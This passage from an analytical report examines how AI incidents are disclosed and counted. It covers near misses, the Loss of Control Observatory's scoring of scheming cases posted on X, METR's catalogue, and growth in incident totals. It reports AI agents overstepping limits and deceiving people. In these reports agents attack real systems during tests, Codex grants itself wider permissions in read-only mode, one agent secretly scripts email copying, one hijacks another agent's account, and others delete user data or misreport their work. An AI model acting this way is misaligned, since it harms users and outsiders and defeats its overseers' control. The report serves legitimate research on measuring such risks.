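|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 97% |
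| Autonomous harm | 100 | 10 | 2 | 3% |

Autonomous harm makes up 9% of the true cases and 3% of the published ones. If the company could detect 60% of its autonomous cases and still published 20% of those, it would publish 12 of them, or 17% of all published cases, and autonomous harm would be overrepresented instead of underrepresented.

Companies also influence how incidents are categorized, because they often provide the only detailed account. OpenAI described its agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Google told the *Journal* that its incidents were not misalignment, because the model stopped once it worked out that the companies were real. Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its models had been told that they had no internet access, and most of the time they treated the real systems as part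 of the exercise.

By that account, most of Anthropic's runs look like accidents, but four of the six are harder to classify because Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and continued the attack. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, but the definition of autonomous harm used here requires only that the system pursued some goal by unauthorised means. An editor who copied the company's description would record three accidents, while one who read the details might record two accidents and one case of autonomous harm.

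Misuse overall could be undercounted even more than autonomous harm, because many small frauds and much misuse of downloaded models may be hidden. It is safer to conclude only that, among the events a developer knows about, misuse is more likely than autonomous harm to become public, and that the gap is widest when the autonomous harm affects nobody outside the company.

### Disclosures that arrived together

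The burst of disclosures in 2026 supports this conclusion, even though it put a good deal of autonomous harm on the public record in a short time. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face break-in, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Such events had been staying hidden, so a sudden burst of disclosures can give the false impression that they usually become public.

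The dated events happened between April and July. Anthropic's earliest incidents took place in April, Google's and the RubyGems hack in May, the Australian one in June and the Hugging Face break-in in July. All of them became public between 16 July and the end of September. Someone who plotted the publication dates would conclude that AI agents began attacking outsiders in mid-July, three months after the earliest of these incidents.

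IST asked whether the clustering of incidents at two leading labs was a coincidence or a sign that models had crossed a shared capability threshold. There are at least two other explanations. One is that each disclosure made the next more likely. Anthropic searched its logs because of OpenAI's announcement, and Irregular notified its clients in the same week that Anthropic contacted it. Another is that journalists had learned what to ask. In terms of the earlier model, p had risen for every company, so events that could safely have been kept quiet in June were risky to hide by September.

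The other explanation is a shared fault. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all used Irregular to test their models, and in each case a fault in the testing environment gave the models access to the internet. OpenAI's post on outside evaluators' tests also attributes that access to a misconfigured testing environment. Irregular's spokesperson told Sabin that the Gemini incident involved the same security issues as those at other labs. Because incidents at four companies came partly from one contractor's mistakes, counting them as independent signs of a general trend would overstate the evidence for that trend. The shared fault does not explain the Hugging Face break-in, which started in a test that OpenAI ran itself.

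Greater capability probably played a part too. OpenAI noted in July that earlier models had met the same obstacle in its testing environment and given up. Anthropic's review might have offered a better test because it covered a known number of runs, with a rate of six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. However, Anthropic does not state what period the runs cover. The absence of any incident before April 2026 suggests that something really did change that spring if the runs go back to February 2025, when Anthropic began running cybersecurity tests, but not if they cover only a few months.

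A search like Anthropic's can also overcorrect, making autonomous harm look more common than it is. In the invented example, suppose a scandal leads the company to search all its logs, so that it detects 80% of its autonomous cases and publishes half of those. It now publishes 40 cases of autonomous harm alongside the usual 60 of misuse, so the share of autonomous harm among published cases rises from 3% to 40%, while its true share stays at 9%. A database that drew on these publications would understate autonomous harm in one year and overstate it in the next, even though the agents' behavior had not changed.

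The direction of the bias after July 2026 is uncertain for events with outside victims, because companies, evaluators and reporters were all searching for such events. Events with no outside victim probably remain underreported. OpenAI's promised framework could show how underreported they are, if it covers training and internal use and if OpenAI publishes both how many logs it searched and what it found.

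## How many near misses go unrecorded?

A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if chance, a person or a safeguard had not stopped it. On 18 July 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and indicated that it might have information about one of them. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic disclosed the event on 9 October, 83 days later, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

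Nobody knows how many AI near misses happen. Medical researchers have found that their field's reporting systems usually miss most events. The fullest collection of AI cases comes from posts on the social network X, so its size depends on what people notice and choose to post as well as on what AI systems do.

### What near misses can show

Near misses can show why harm is rising, which a count of harms alone can't. Suppose an AI agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions in a year and a safeguard stops 99% of them, leaving 990 near misses and 10 harms. The next year, there are 20 harms. If the agent attempted twice as many harmful actions and the safeguard still stopped 99%, there were 1,980 near misses, and the agent's behavior needs to improve. If the agent attempted 1,000 again but the safeguard stopped only 98%, there were 980 near misses, and the safeguard needs to improve.

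Near misses are also more common, so chance changes their total by a smaller percentage. A yearly count that averages 10 will often fall between 7 and 13, within about 30% of its average. A count that averages 990 usually stays within about 3%.

In the same example, harm doubled when the safeguard weakened, while near misses fell slightly, from 990 to 980. A falling number of near misses can therefore be a bad sign, and someone who sees only that number might mistake it for progress.

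It can be hard to decide what counts as a near miss. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, after its context was reset, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports, and OpenAI was unsure why it had written them. If a monitor or a person interrupted the agent, this was a near miss. If the agent dropped the plan itself, the case is closer to that of the robot that detects its own fault and shuts down, which the AIID's editors usually leave out. Either way, only OpenAI could have told the public about it.

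The OECD can class something as an AI hazard before anything has gone wrong, so a hazard need not be a near miss. The OECD's monitor, AIM, applies the label to the development and funding of AI-enabled weapons and to entries about possible future misuse. AIM's hazard total therefore can't serve as a count of near misses.

### What medicine found when it checked

Hospitals have had incident reporting systems for far longer than AI companies, and investigators have checked them against patients' records. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (2012) did this in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Doctors had already reviewed the records of a sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, and identified events in which care had harmed them. The investigators asked the hospitals which of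 these events their staff had reported. The hospitals' systems had captured an estimated 14%.

All the hospitals in the sample had a reporting system, but according to their administrators, staff had not thought of 62% of the events as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff normally reported but had not reported this time. Most of the unreported events were therefore ones that staff saw but didn't regard as incidents. Similarly, a programmer who restores a folder that a coding agent deleted, and then carries on working, may not think of the deletion as an incident.

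Harmful drug reactions go unreported at an even higher rate. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated the share of harmful reactions missing from official reporting schemes. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half ran from 82% to 98%. To get the true number of reactions, one would multiply the reported cases by about 6 if 82% went unreported, and by 50 if 98% did.

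Most serious reactions also went unreported. In the studies of general practice that allowed a comparison, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones, so doctors were about four times as likely to report a serious reaction as a reaction of any kind. In the hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%.

We can't apply these percentages to AI. Both studies looked at harm to patients, which researchers could later find in medical records. A near miss leaves no injury to find, so it is probably even less likely to be recorded. Medicine also had trained staff, standard forms and, in many places, a professional duty to report, few of which exist in AI outside the largest companies. Aviation is better at recording near misses partly because it protects pilots who report their own mistakes, and few AI users or developers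 have similar protection. Probably only a small fraction of AI near misses become public, but we can't tell from the medical studies whether that fraction is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

### Heinrich's ratio and its critics

If near misses occurred in a fixed ratio to disasters, we could predict the number of disasters by counting near misses. Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, proposed such a ratio in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that of every 330 similar accidents to a worker, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle and concluded that reducing small mishaps at the bottom would reduce deaths at the top in proportion.

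Safety researchers have largely rejected that conclusion. Fred Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, points out that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's records have not survived, and that his descriptions of it changed between editions of the book. The more serious objection is that major accidents often have different causes from minor ones. For example, handrails and better shoes prevent falls, but not accidents caused by a faulty pressure valve.

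An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that the plant itself was safe. Those rates reflected accidents such as slips and strains, not the handling of flammable liquid that led to the explosion.

Heinrich's ratio would give unreliable predictions for AI. Applied to the 698 cases that the X collection found in five months, it would predict two major disasters among the next 698. But most of those cases involve a coding agent that damaged its own user's files or misreported its work. A thousand more like them would be little help in estimating the chance that, for instance, an agent copies itself to computers its developer doesn't control.

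A near miss is still informative about a serious event if the two would share a cause and differ only in the last step. Near misses are therefore more useful for judging how bad an event could have been than for counting events. The research organisation METR takes this approach in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR rates how far each agent knowingly went beyond its task and how much it did to hide this. It highlights cases that came close to meeting the requirements for a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run outside their developer's control. METR adds that the agents seem far from able to keep such a deployment going against a determined effort to shut it down.

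### How researchers collected agents' misbehaviour from X

The Loss of Control Observatory is the largest public collection of such cases. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method. Mylius also built the classifier for MIT's incident tracker.

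They define "scheming" as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the user or developer. Their count is much broader, covering any "scheming-related" behaviour. This includes covert behaviour that doesn't serve a goal of the system's own, and open disobedience, such as an agent ignoring an instruction to stop.

The collection has four steps. First, the researchers searched X for posts that mentioned an AI system, contained either wording that suggested misbehaviour ("lie", "bypass", "without permission") or an expression of alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. They wanted transcripts, or records of what the system had written or done, because a complaint alone can't be checked.

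Next, a cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot that clearly showed the behaviour, and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than an ordinary error. The instructions excluded jokes, advertisements, hallucinations, proper refusals and cases where the user had deliberately provoked the system.

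Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same event. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then combined groups that shared some wording and involved the same product and action within 60 days. The largest groups got a further review.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | – |
| Posts left after screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
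| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

The posts date from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about an agent called OpenClaw, which deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop. Without the last step, this one event would have made up a large share of the results.

### What the 698 incidents are like

The 0–9 score mainly rates the strength of the evidence, not the severity of the event. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, the minimum for inclusion. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. These scores don't mean that most events were moderately dangerous. A trivial act with a complete transcript can score higher than a serious one with a cropped screenshot, although the top scores also require more strategic behaviour.

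The incident with an 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later shared the instructions he had given it, which did not explicitly ask for anything like this.

The scoring model rated harm separately, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe most of the harm as limited, minor or easy to undo. Programmers usually have backups. Many of the incidents caused so little damage that they are better seen as near misses. In one, OpenAI's Codex was running in read-only mode. It acknowledged the restriction in its reasoning, then gave itself wider permissions and wrote a file.

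There are exceptions. Claude Code ran a command that destroyed a live system holding two and a half years of students' work. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent tokens worth about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for a tiny sum, and the token's price fell by 60%.

Under the scheme used here, however, not all of these exceptions count as autonomous harm. The stranger manipulated the agent, so the lost tokens look like misuse. Google's Antigravity wiped a user's entire drive after he asked it to clear a cache, which looks like a misunderstanding and so an accident. One agent lost access to the chat service Discord and took over another agent's account to keep posting, which is a much better example of autonomous harm. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that poor comprehension could explain the most damaging cases just as well as scheming. Their figure of 698 therefore counts cases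 of suspicious behaviour with evidence attached, and an unknown, smaller number of those are autonomous harm.

### How reliable is the scoring?

To test the scoring, two expert reviewers independently scored 52 posts and then agreed on a consensus score for each, usually the average of their two scores. The reviewers' weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.70. Nine language models then scored the same posts three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.77 with the consensus, and its scores were the most consistent across the three runs.

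The model agreed with the reviewers' average score more closely than the two reviewers agreed with each other, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. Averaging two people's scores cancels some of their individual errors, so a third reviewer of the same quality would probably also agree with the average more closely than the first two agreed with each other. The researchers also chose this model as the best of nine using the same 52 posts on which they reported its score, which tends to inflate that score.

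A bigger problem is that the 52 posts were selected to include examples of each behaviour the researchers were looking for, whereas only about 1 in 200 screened posts scored 5. When a score is this rare, as with the rarest labels in MIT's tracker, even a tiny error rate can make many of the recorded cases false. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to just 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 cases (41%) would be false. A test of 52 posts is too small to detect an error that happens once in 500. Reviewers could settle this by reading a random 100 of the 895 and reporting how many were scored correctly.

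The removal of duplicates has faults too, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. The software had merged five posts about Replit's coding agent, and the review split them into five incidents. According to the paper's descriptions, two of the posts report the deletion of a live database during a code freeze, two report a different case in which the agent wiped a codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several companies' mishaps. The correct count may therefore be two events rather than five.

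The deleted database held records on more than 1,200 executives, which matches the one Jason Lemkin lost in July 2025, three months before the collection period began. An old event can therefore be counted as a new incident when someone retells it. The number of extra cases here is small, but the researchers reviewed only groups of three or more posts, so similar mistakes could remain among pairs of posts. The software can also merge separate events, as it did with six users' losses to Claude until the review separated them.

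The appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for "manual review" of duplicates, so the same model may have scored the posts and helped decide which ones described the same event.

### What the AIID misses

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared their results with the AIID and found that it had captured "only a small fraction" of the incidents. They give no number, so we can't use the comparison to calculate the probability that an incident is recorded. Later figures show the difference in scale. Atherton counted 148 new incidents of every kind in the AIID for May, June and July 2026, while the Observatory counted 306 in July alone.

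Part of that gap is deliberate, because the AIID leaves out ordinary inconvenience. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes a case from the Observatory in which an Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent apparently removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class to get its own user a place. The agent apologised but couldn't restore the other member's position. An AIID editor could reasonably reject the case as an ordinary inconvenience.

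The rest of the gap is real underreporting, since technical mishaps seldom attract journalists. The comparison is good evidence that news-based databases miss most technical misbehaviour by agents, but it can't show how many of the missed cases would count as incidents under the databases' own rules.

AIM did record the Observatory's July figures, but as one incident. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* is a single entry about a report of more than 300 incidents, so readers can infer little from the label "incident" about how many events an entry covers.

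### A fivefold rise, then a dip

The number of incidents rose steeply during the five months. The researchers compared the first 32 days with the last 32 and used two other counts from X as a baseline.

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts left after screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
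| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

The three rows grew at different rates, whereas they should have grown at a similar pace if people had only begun to complain more about AI. This is the best evidence in the paper that something else changed too. It also partly addresses the concern about false cases. A scoring model with a constant error rate would have produced only 1.7 times as many of them, so errors alone can't account for the fivefold rise.

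A statistical model in the appendix gives more cautious estimates. It puts growth at about 1.3% a day, or nearly fivefold over the 120 days between the two periods. Adjusting for the volume of screened posts and negative posts lowers the estimate to about 0.8% a day, or 2.6-fold. This suggests that a good part of the rise accompanied increased discussion, though a substantial part did not.

The Observatory has continued counting, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives its figures as 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July and 1,664 for the year so far. Headlines presented July as a near doubling, which is correct but easy to misread. July was a return to the level of late winter, with 9.9 incidents a day compared with 10.0 in the paper's final period (319 incidents in 32 days).

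If the total of 1,664 runs to the end of July, the months from January to May averaged 240 incidents each. June was a third below that average and July a quarter above it, so June was the more unusual month. Agents' behaviour did not change that much from month to month, so the count must respond strongly to something else, such as product launches, viral stories or changes in the search.

### Who posts, and what they post

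According to Eastern Eye, most of the Observatory's 2026 cases came from software developers using AI at work. This is expected, since X has many technology professionals among its users. The search terms listed in the paper are also in English. A hospital clerk whose scheduling assistant quietly cancels appointments is unlikely to post a transcript on X, and doing so may be illegal. Developers also often work under confidentiality rules. The collection therefore overrepresents coding agents compared with AI in health care, schools or government, and the true number of cases must be higher than the number recorded.

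The posts may also be misleading. Anyone can edit a screenshot, and the main defence is the scoring model's assessment of whether a post is plausible. A link to a shared conversation is far harder to fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues want future versions to rely more on such links, but they cover only chatbot conversations, and most of the cases come from coding agents.

Misreading is probably a more common problem than forgery. Several of the published examples rest on what a system wrote after its user accused it of something. In one, an agent recommended a technical design that kept it at the centre of the work, then "admitted" to a bias towards control when the user challenged it. Such a confession is weak evidence of a motive, as is the Replit agent's account of its own panic. Cases are much stronger when the transcript shows the action itself, such as a changed permission or a deleted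 folder.

A user can also cause the behaviour. The scoring model's instructions give a 0 to most cases where someone deliberately provoked the system, but a screenshot shows only the part of the conversation the user chose to share. Whoever set up an agent may have told it weeks earlier to be ruthless, or to do whatever it takes. The owner in the matplotlib case published his instructions, which ruled out the simplest version of this explanation. Most of the other 697 incidents had no such check.

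New products may have the largest effect. OpenClaw, which lets people run an agent with access to their email and files, came out in November 2025, and developers released at least eight more capable models during the collection period. Far more people were letting agents act on their behalf in March than in October. Neither baseline accounts for this, because people can complain about AI without using an agent. If the number of agent users grew fivefold, the count would have risen about fivefold even if agents had not become less obedient. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept this and do not claim to have measured a change in how likely models are to misbehave.

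Publicity can raise the count by reminding people of things that have already happened to them and by making an ordinary annoyance look worth posting. The email deletion and the matplotlib dispute both went viral in the last period of the study, which also supplied the figure of 319. Software removed the repeated posts about those two events, but it can't remove posts from people who were prompted by those stories to share their own.

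The same thing could have happened in July, when news broke of the attack on Hugging Face. The Observatory could test this with its daily figures. If June's rate of 5.3 a day had continued until 15 July, the day before the first disclosure, the remaining 16 days must have averaged about 14 a day for the month to total 306. A jump of that size in the middle of the month would suggest that publicity caused the increase, while a steady rise from the first days of July would suggest another cause.

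### Records that don't depend on posting

A developer's logs avoid some of these problems because they exist whether or not anyone finds the event interesting. METR's catalogue draws heavily on such records. It lists 44 incidents: 18 from METR's own tests of models, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the documents that accompany a new model), three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

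Selection affects even this list. METR found more than 100 solutions in its tests that it judged to be cheating, but included only the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting after a quick review. The list also depends on what companies publish, so a company that wrote shorter documents would appear to have better-behaved models. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 incidents from public sources, most likely because its system cards describe such incidents in detail.

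METR reports that 25 of the 44 agents both overreached and deceived someone to some degree, and that none of them took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught all of them. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be the least likely to appear in the catalogue. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

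### Which way missing near misses push the balance

Whether a near miss becomes public depends heavily on whether it involves misuse or an accident. Companies publish some of the misuse they block, since a report about a banned fraudster reflects well on them. Nobody publishes similar reports about accidents that were caught in time. When an accountant notices that a chatbot has invented a tax rule and corrects it before the return goes out, the only trace is a deleted sentence. People catch AI errors like this every day, so corrected accidents are almost certainly the most common kind of near miss and among the least recorded.

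Blocked autonomous actions leave a trace in a log, but few people read it. If a coding agent tries to delete a protected folder and gets an error message, its user may never notice. AI agents seem to have made crude, unsuccessful attempts to hack the Canadian government's archives on 28 May and 9 June 2026. The public learned of the attempts only on 28 September, when the research group Transluce reported them, and Transluce could not say with confidence whose agents were responsible. As a measure of how often things nearly go wrong, news-based databases therefore understate accidents and autonomous harm relative to misuse.

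Collecting transcripts corrects the under-recording of near misses for autonomous harm but not for accidents. The Observatory instructs its scoring model to reject hallucinations and treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, so it deliberately discards accidental near misses, which other databases fail to record by default. Its count of agents' misbehaviour may also include misread transcripts and plain mistakes.

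Merging the two kinds of source can easily overstate the share of autonomous harm. The Observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July 2026, and the AIID added 148 between May and July. If every Observatory case counted as autonomous harm, that category would make up at least 76% of the combined 612 incidents, compared with less than 1% in the AIID breakdown with MIT's labels. If instead nine in ten of the Observatory's cases were accidents, and the AIID's 148 contained no autonomous harm, the share would be about 8%. The difference between 76% and 8% comes entirely from how one reads the transcripts in the same posts.

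## Does a rising count mean rising risk?

The number of recorded AI incidents has risen every year since 2022, including by about half in 2025. Risk can mean total harm or harm per use, and neither necessarily rises with the count.

### The totals so far

The most quoted series comes from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) that uses the AIID's data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives 123 for 2023, up 32.3% from 2022, which implies about 93 that year.

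The AI Incident Database (AIID) has kept growing in 2026. It added 109 incident numbers from February to April and 148 from May to July. By late September its front page showed number 1,697, so it had added another 79 in about seven weeks, about the same weekly pace as from May to July.

The OECD's monitor, AIM, grows faster because software adds its entries. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives an average of about 330 incidents a month for 2025. According to ComplexDiscovery, the count reached 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. In the six months to November 2026, AIM added about 4,400 entries, including hazards, or about 730 a month. If 63% of those were incidents, as in older entries, AIM added roughly 465 incidents a month, though some may describe older events.

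AIM's incident count is much smaller after cleaning. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 entries labelled as incidents in about May 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether harm had occurred, merged duplicates and counted 6,129 from AIM up to 6 September, although AIM had grown in the meantime. Part of the drop came from events that were counted under the AIID or AIAAIC instead, because those databases already held them.

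### How late entries change a year's total

Incidents in these annual totals are assigned to the year they happened, so a year's total keeps growing after the year ends as late reports are added. Cybernews researchers counted 346 incidents for 2025, and Stanford counted 362. The gap is under 5%, and could be explained by Stanford downloading the data slightly later.

Going by the dates in Atherton's two roundups for 2026, 74 of the 257 incidents the AIID added between February and July happened in 2025, and 26 happened earlier. If Stanford took its 2025 figure before May, the total for that year had reached at least 403 by the end of July. If it took the figure before February, the total had reached about 436, a fifth more than the figure Stanford published.

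The total for 2023 later grew by a similar amount. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reports 233 incidents in 2024, a 56.4% increase over 2023, which implies 149 for 2023. The previous year's edition reported 123, so late entries had raised the total by 21%.

Late entry can make a rise look like a fall. Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, downloaded the AIID's data on 16 January 2024 and found 54, 33, 14 and 22 incidents in the four quarters of 2023. It concluded that companies seemed to be starting to prevent incidents. But 2023 had ended only two weeks earlier, and at least 26 more events from that year were added later. Even if all 26 belonged to the second half, that half would have had 62 incidents against 87 in the first, so late entry may not explain the whole drop. But it makes the counts for the last two quarters useless as evidence that companies had improved.

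The growth rate also depends on which version of a year's total one uses.

| Comparison | Earlier year | Later year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024, first published counts | 123 | 233 | 89% |
| 2023 to 2024, with 2023 revised | 149 | 233 | 56% |
| 2024 to 2025, as published | 233 | 362 | 55% |
| 2024 to 2025, if 2024 had grown by 21% | 282 | 362 | 28% |

The last row is hypothetical. Stanford's 2026 edition repeats the previous edition's count of 233 for 2024, although the AIID has since added more events from that year. Whether or not this was intentional, it means the report compares two totals of about the same age, which is fairer. The 55% growth rate for 2025 is therefore more trustworthy than the 56% for 2024, which compares a new total with one that had an extra year of additions.

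Some entries are late because nobody had looked for the event. In September 2026, the AIID added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant arrested in 2022 for using a licence-plate reader system to watch his estranged wife. Other entries are late because editors could not have known about AI's role at the time. In the same week, the AIID added an October 2024 knife attack in Zürich in which, according to the indictment, the attacker had used ChatGPT for planning.

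Incident dates can be uncertain. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched with company filings, 865 (46%) had no reported start date, so the researchers used the date under which a database listed the event. A harm that began in 2023 can therefore be counted as a 2025 incident.

The same data can show incidents rising or falling in 2026, depending on whether they are counted by the date they were entered or the date they happened. The AIID added 257 incidents in six months, a pace of 514 a year. Only 153 of those happened in 2026, so even with the entries made in January, the count by event date might be lower than in 2025.

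### Four causes of growth

In the formula used so far, the recorded count is exposure times harm per unit of exposure times recording probability. The recording probability has two parts that change for different reasons. Call s the chance that a harmful event becomes public, usually through a news story, and d the chance that the database then includes it. Between year 1 and year 2 the count changes by

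R₂ / R₁ = (E₂ / E₁) × (h₂ / h₁) × (s₂ / s₁) × (d₂ / d₁)

The four ratios stand for more use, more harm per use, more reporting and changed collection. The first two multiply to give the change in real harm, N₂ / N₁. The last two multiply to give the change in recording probability, q₂ / q₁. So

R₂ / R₁ = (N₂ / N₁) × (q₂ / q₁)

The count grows exactly as fast as harm only if the database misses the same share of events each year (q₂ = q₁ in the formula). A database that misses 99% of events in both years still gives the right growth rate. If it misses 99% in the first year and 98% in the second, the count doubles without any change in harm. The common argument that the bias cancels because a database misses most events every year is therefore true only when that share stays constant.

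In the following invented example, recorded incidents double while harm stays flat.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 50 million | 100 million | × 2 |
| Harmful events per million uses | 200 | 100 | × 0.5 |
| Harmful events | 10,000 | 10,000 | × 1 |
| Share that become public | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Share of public events that the database includes | 50% | 67% | × 1.33 |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 | × 2 |

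The system in this example has become twice as safe per use. Neither change in recording is dramatic, yet together they double the count.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days, which offers a way to check whether the AIID's chance of recording an incident stays constant. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these collisions with the AIID's monthly count of self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. If the chance were constant, the two series should rise and fall together, but their correlation was only 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

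The test is harsh because the AIID had between zero and four such incidents a month, so chance alone would obscure any relationship, and because its series included Tesla cars, which a human driver supervises. Still, the result does not support the idea that the probability of an incident being recorded stays constant.

### Evidence for each cause

Increased use is the best documented of the four explanations. ChatGPT's weekly users nearly tripled during 2025, and enterprise spending on access to the leading models grew 25-fold between 2023 and 2025, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. That growth could be several times what is needed to explain the entire rise in incidents.

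There is little evidence that each use of AI has become more harmful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the worst incidents are getting worse, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025, but a count of incidents doesn't measure severity. The Loss of Control Observatory reported a fivefold rise in agents' misbehaviour, but this doesn't establish whether each use became riskier, because nobody knows how many more people were using agents.

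Several people who work with the data think that reporting has increased. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny. The Decoder quotes a caveat from the 2023 AI Index that tracking had improved as awareness grew and that older incidents might be underreported. Databases can also generate coverage. Abraham and colleagues describe how, four days after an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model", the *Guardian* ran a headline saying that a "study" had found industrial-scale fraud. A story like that prompts editors to look for more cases, and some of those cases then enter the same database.

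Changes in collection are the easiest to see in the data. In his roundup for February to April 2026, Atherton reports searching Southeastern European news and fact-checking sites for incidents the database had missed. Of the 14 pre-2025 incidents the database added in those months, eight are Croatian or Bulgarian cases of manipulated or AI-generated video and audio. The Kosovo search and a number of self-driving cases came next. Partly for that reason, the group that covers robots, vehicles and other physical systems grew from 7 entries in one quarter to 18 in the next.

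AIM's count can also grow faster than the number of incidents, since one event can produce many entries. In the search by Mengesha and colleagues, entries on chatbots and self-harm grew nearly tenfold in a year, while the real cases behind them rose only from one to three. The OECD also plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to the monitor, which would improve it but make the count jump as soon as they were added.

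### Harm as a share of AI news

According to OECD's *AIM* page, incidents get more media attention than before but "they've actually gone down as a share of all AI news". As an invented example of how both can be true, suppose a news archive holds 2,000 stories about AI one year, 100 of them about harm, and 7,500 the next, 300 of them about harm. Harm stories have tripled, but their share has fallen from 5% to 4%.

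The falling share is some evidence against the idea that the count rose because editors lost interest in everything about AI except its failures. It does not show that AI became safer, because it is a share of all AI news, including company valuations, product launches and ministers' speeches, and a stock market boom can double that total without anyone using AI more. Growth in reporting could also still explain the rise, since more stories about AI mean more reporters on the subject, who will come across more harms even if they spend a smaller part of their time on them.

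Estimating harm per use would require dividing by the amount of use. Estimating total harm would require the number of reports of harm and a reason to believe that the probability of a harm being recorded had stayed the same.

### When routine harms stop being news

The chance that an incident gets recorded can also fall over time. The first lawyer to file citations invented by AI gets wide news coverage, but the five-hundredth may not be reported even locally. If the number of harmful incidents doubles while journalists become half as likely to report each one, the recorded count stays flat.

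The self-driving record may contain this effect. Abraham and colleagues found that between December 2020 and November 2024 the number of incidents stayed level while the number per million miles fell, though the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). They interpret this as a sign that the incidents came from more driving rather than more dangerous driving. The same pattern would appear if reporters lost interest, because reported incidents per mile equal h × q, the incident rate times the share reported, and a fall in either lowers it. California's compulsory collision reports could separate the two explanations, because companies must file them whether or not a collision is newsworthy.

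Some routine harms are still recorded after the press loses interest in them. Of the 19 incidents that Atherton groups as failures of formal records between May and July 2026, 11 concern false or faulty AI-generated material in court cases. Judges write down their reasons for sanctioning a lawyer whether or not a newspaper covers the case. Nine of the 11 date from 2024 or 2025, which suggests that someone was working through a backlog rather than following breaking news. No judge writes up a chatbot's false answer about a tax form, so as such mistakes become ordinary, they should drop out of the record faster than invented citations do.

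Atherton told Booth that it is important not to let present harms become "part of the background noise". A database built on news would miss nearly all harms that had become that routine.

### An index of incidents against use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report on insuring AI agents, tries to measure whether leading AI systems have become more reliable per use. Its model is the road safety statistic of deaths per mile driven. Nobody has a complete count of AI harms, so the report combines four partial series into an incident index:

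- AIID incidents that involve generative or other leading AI systems
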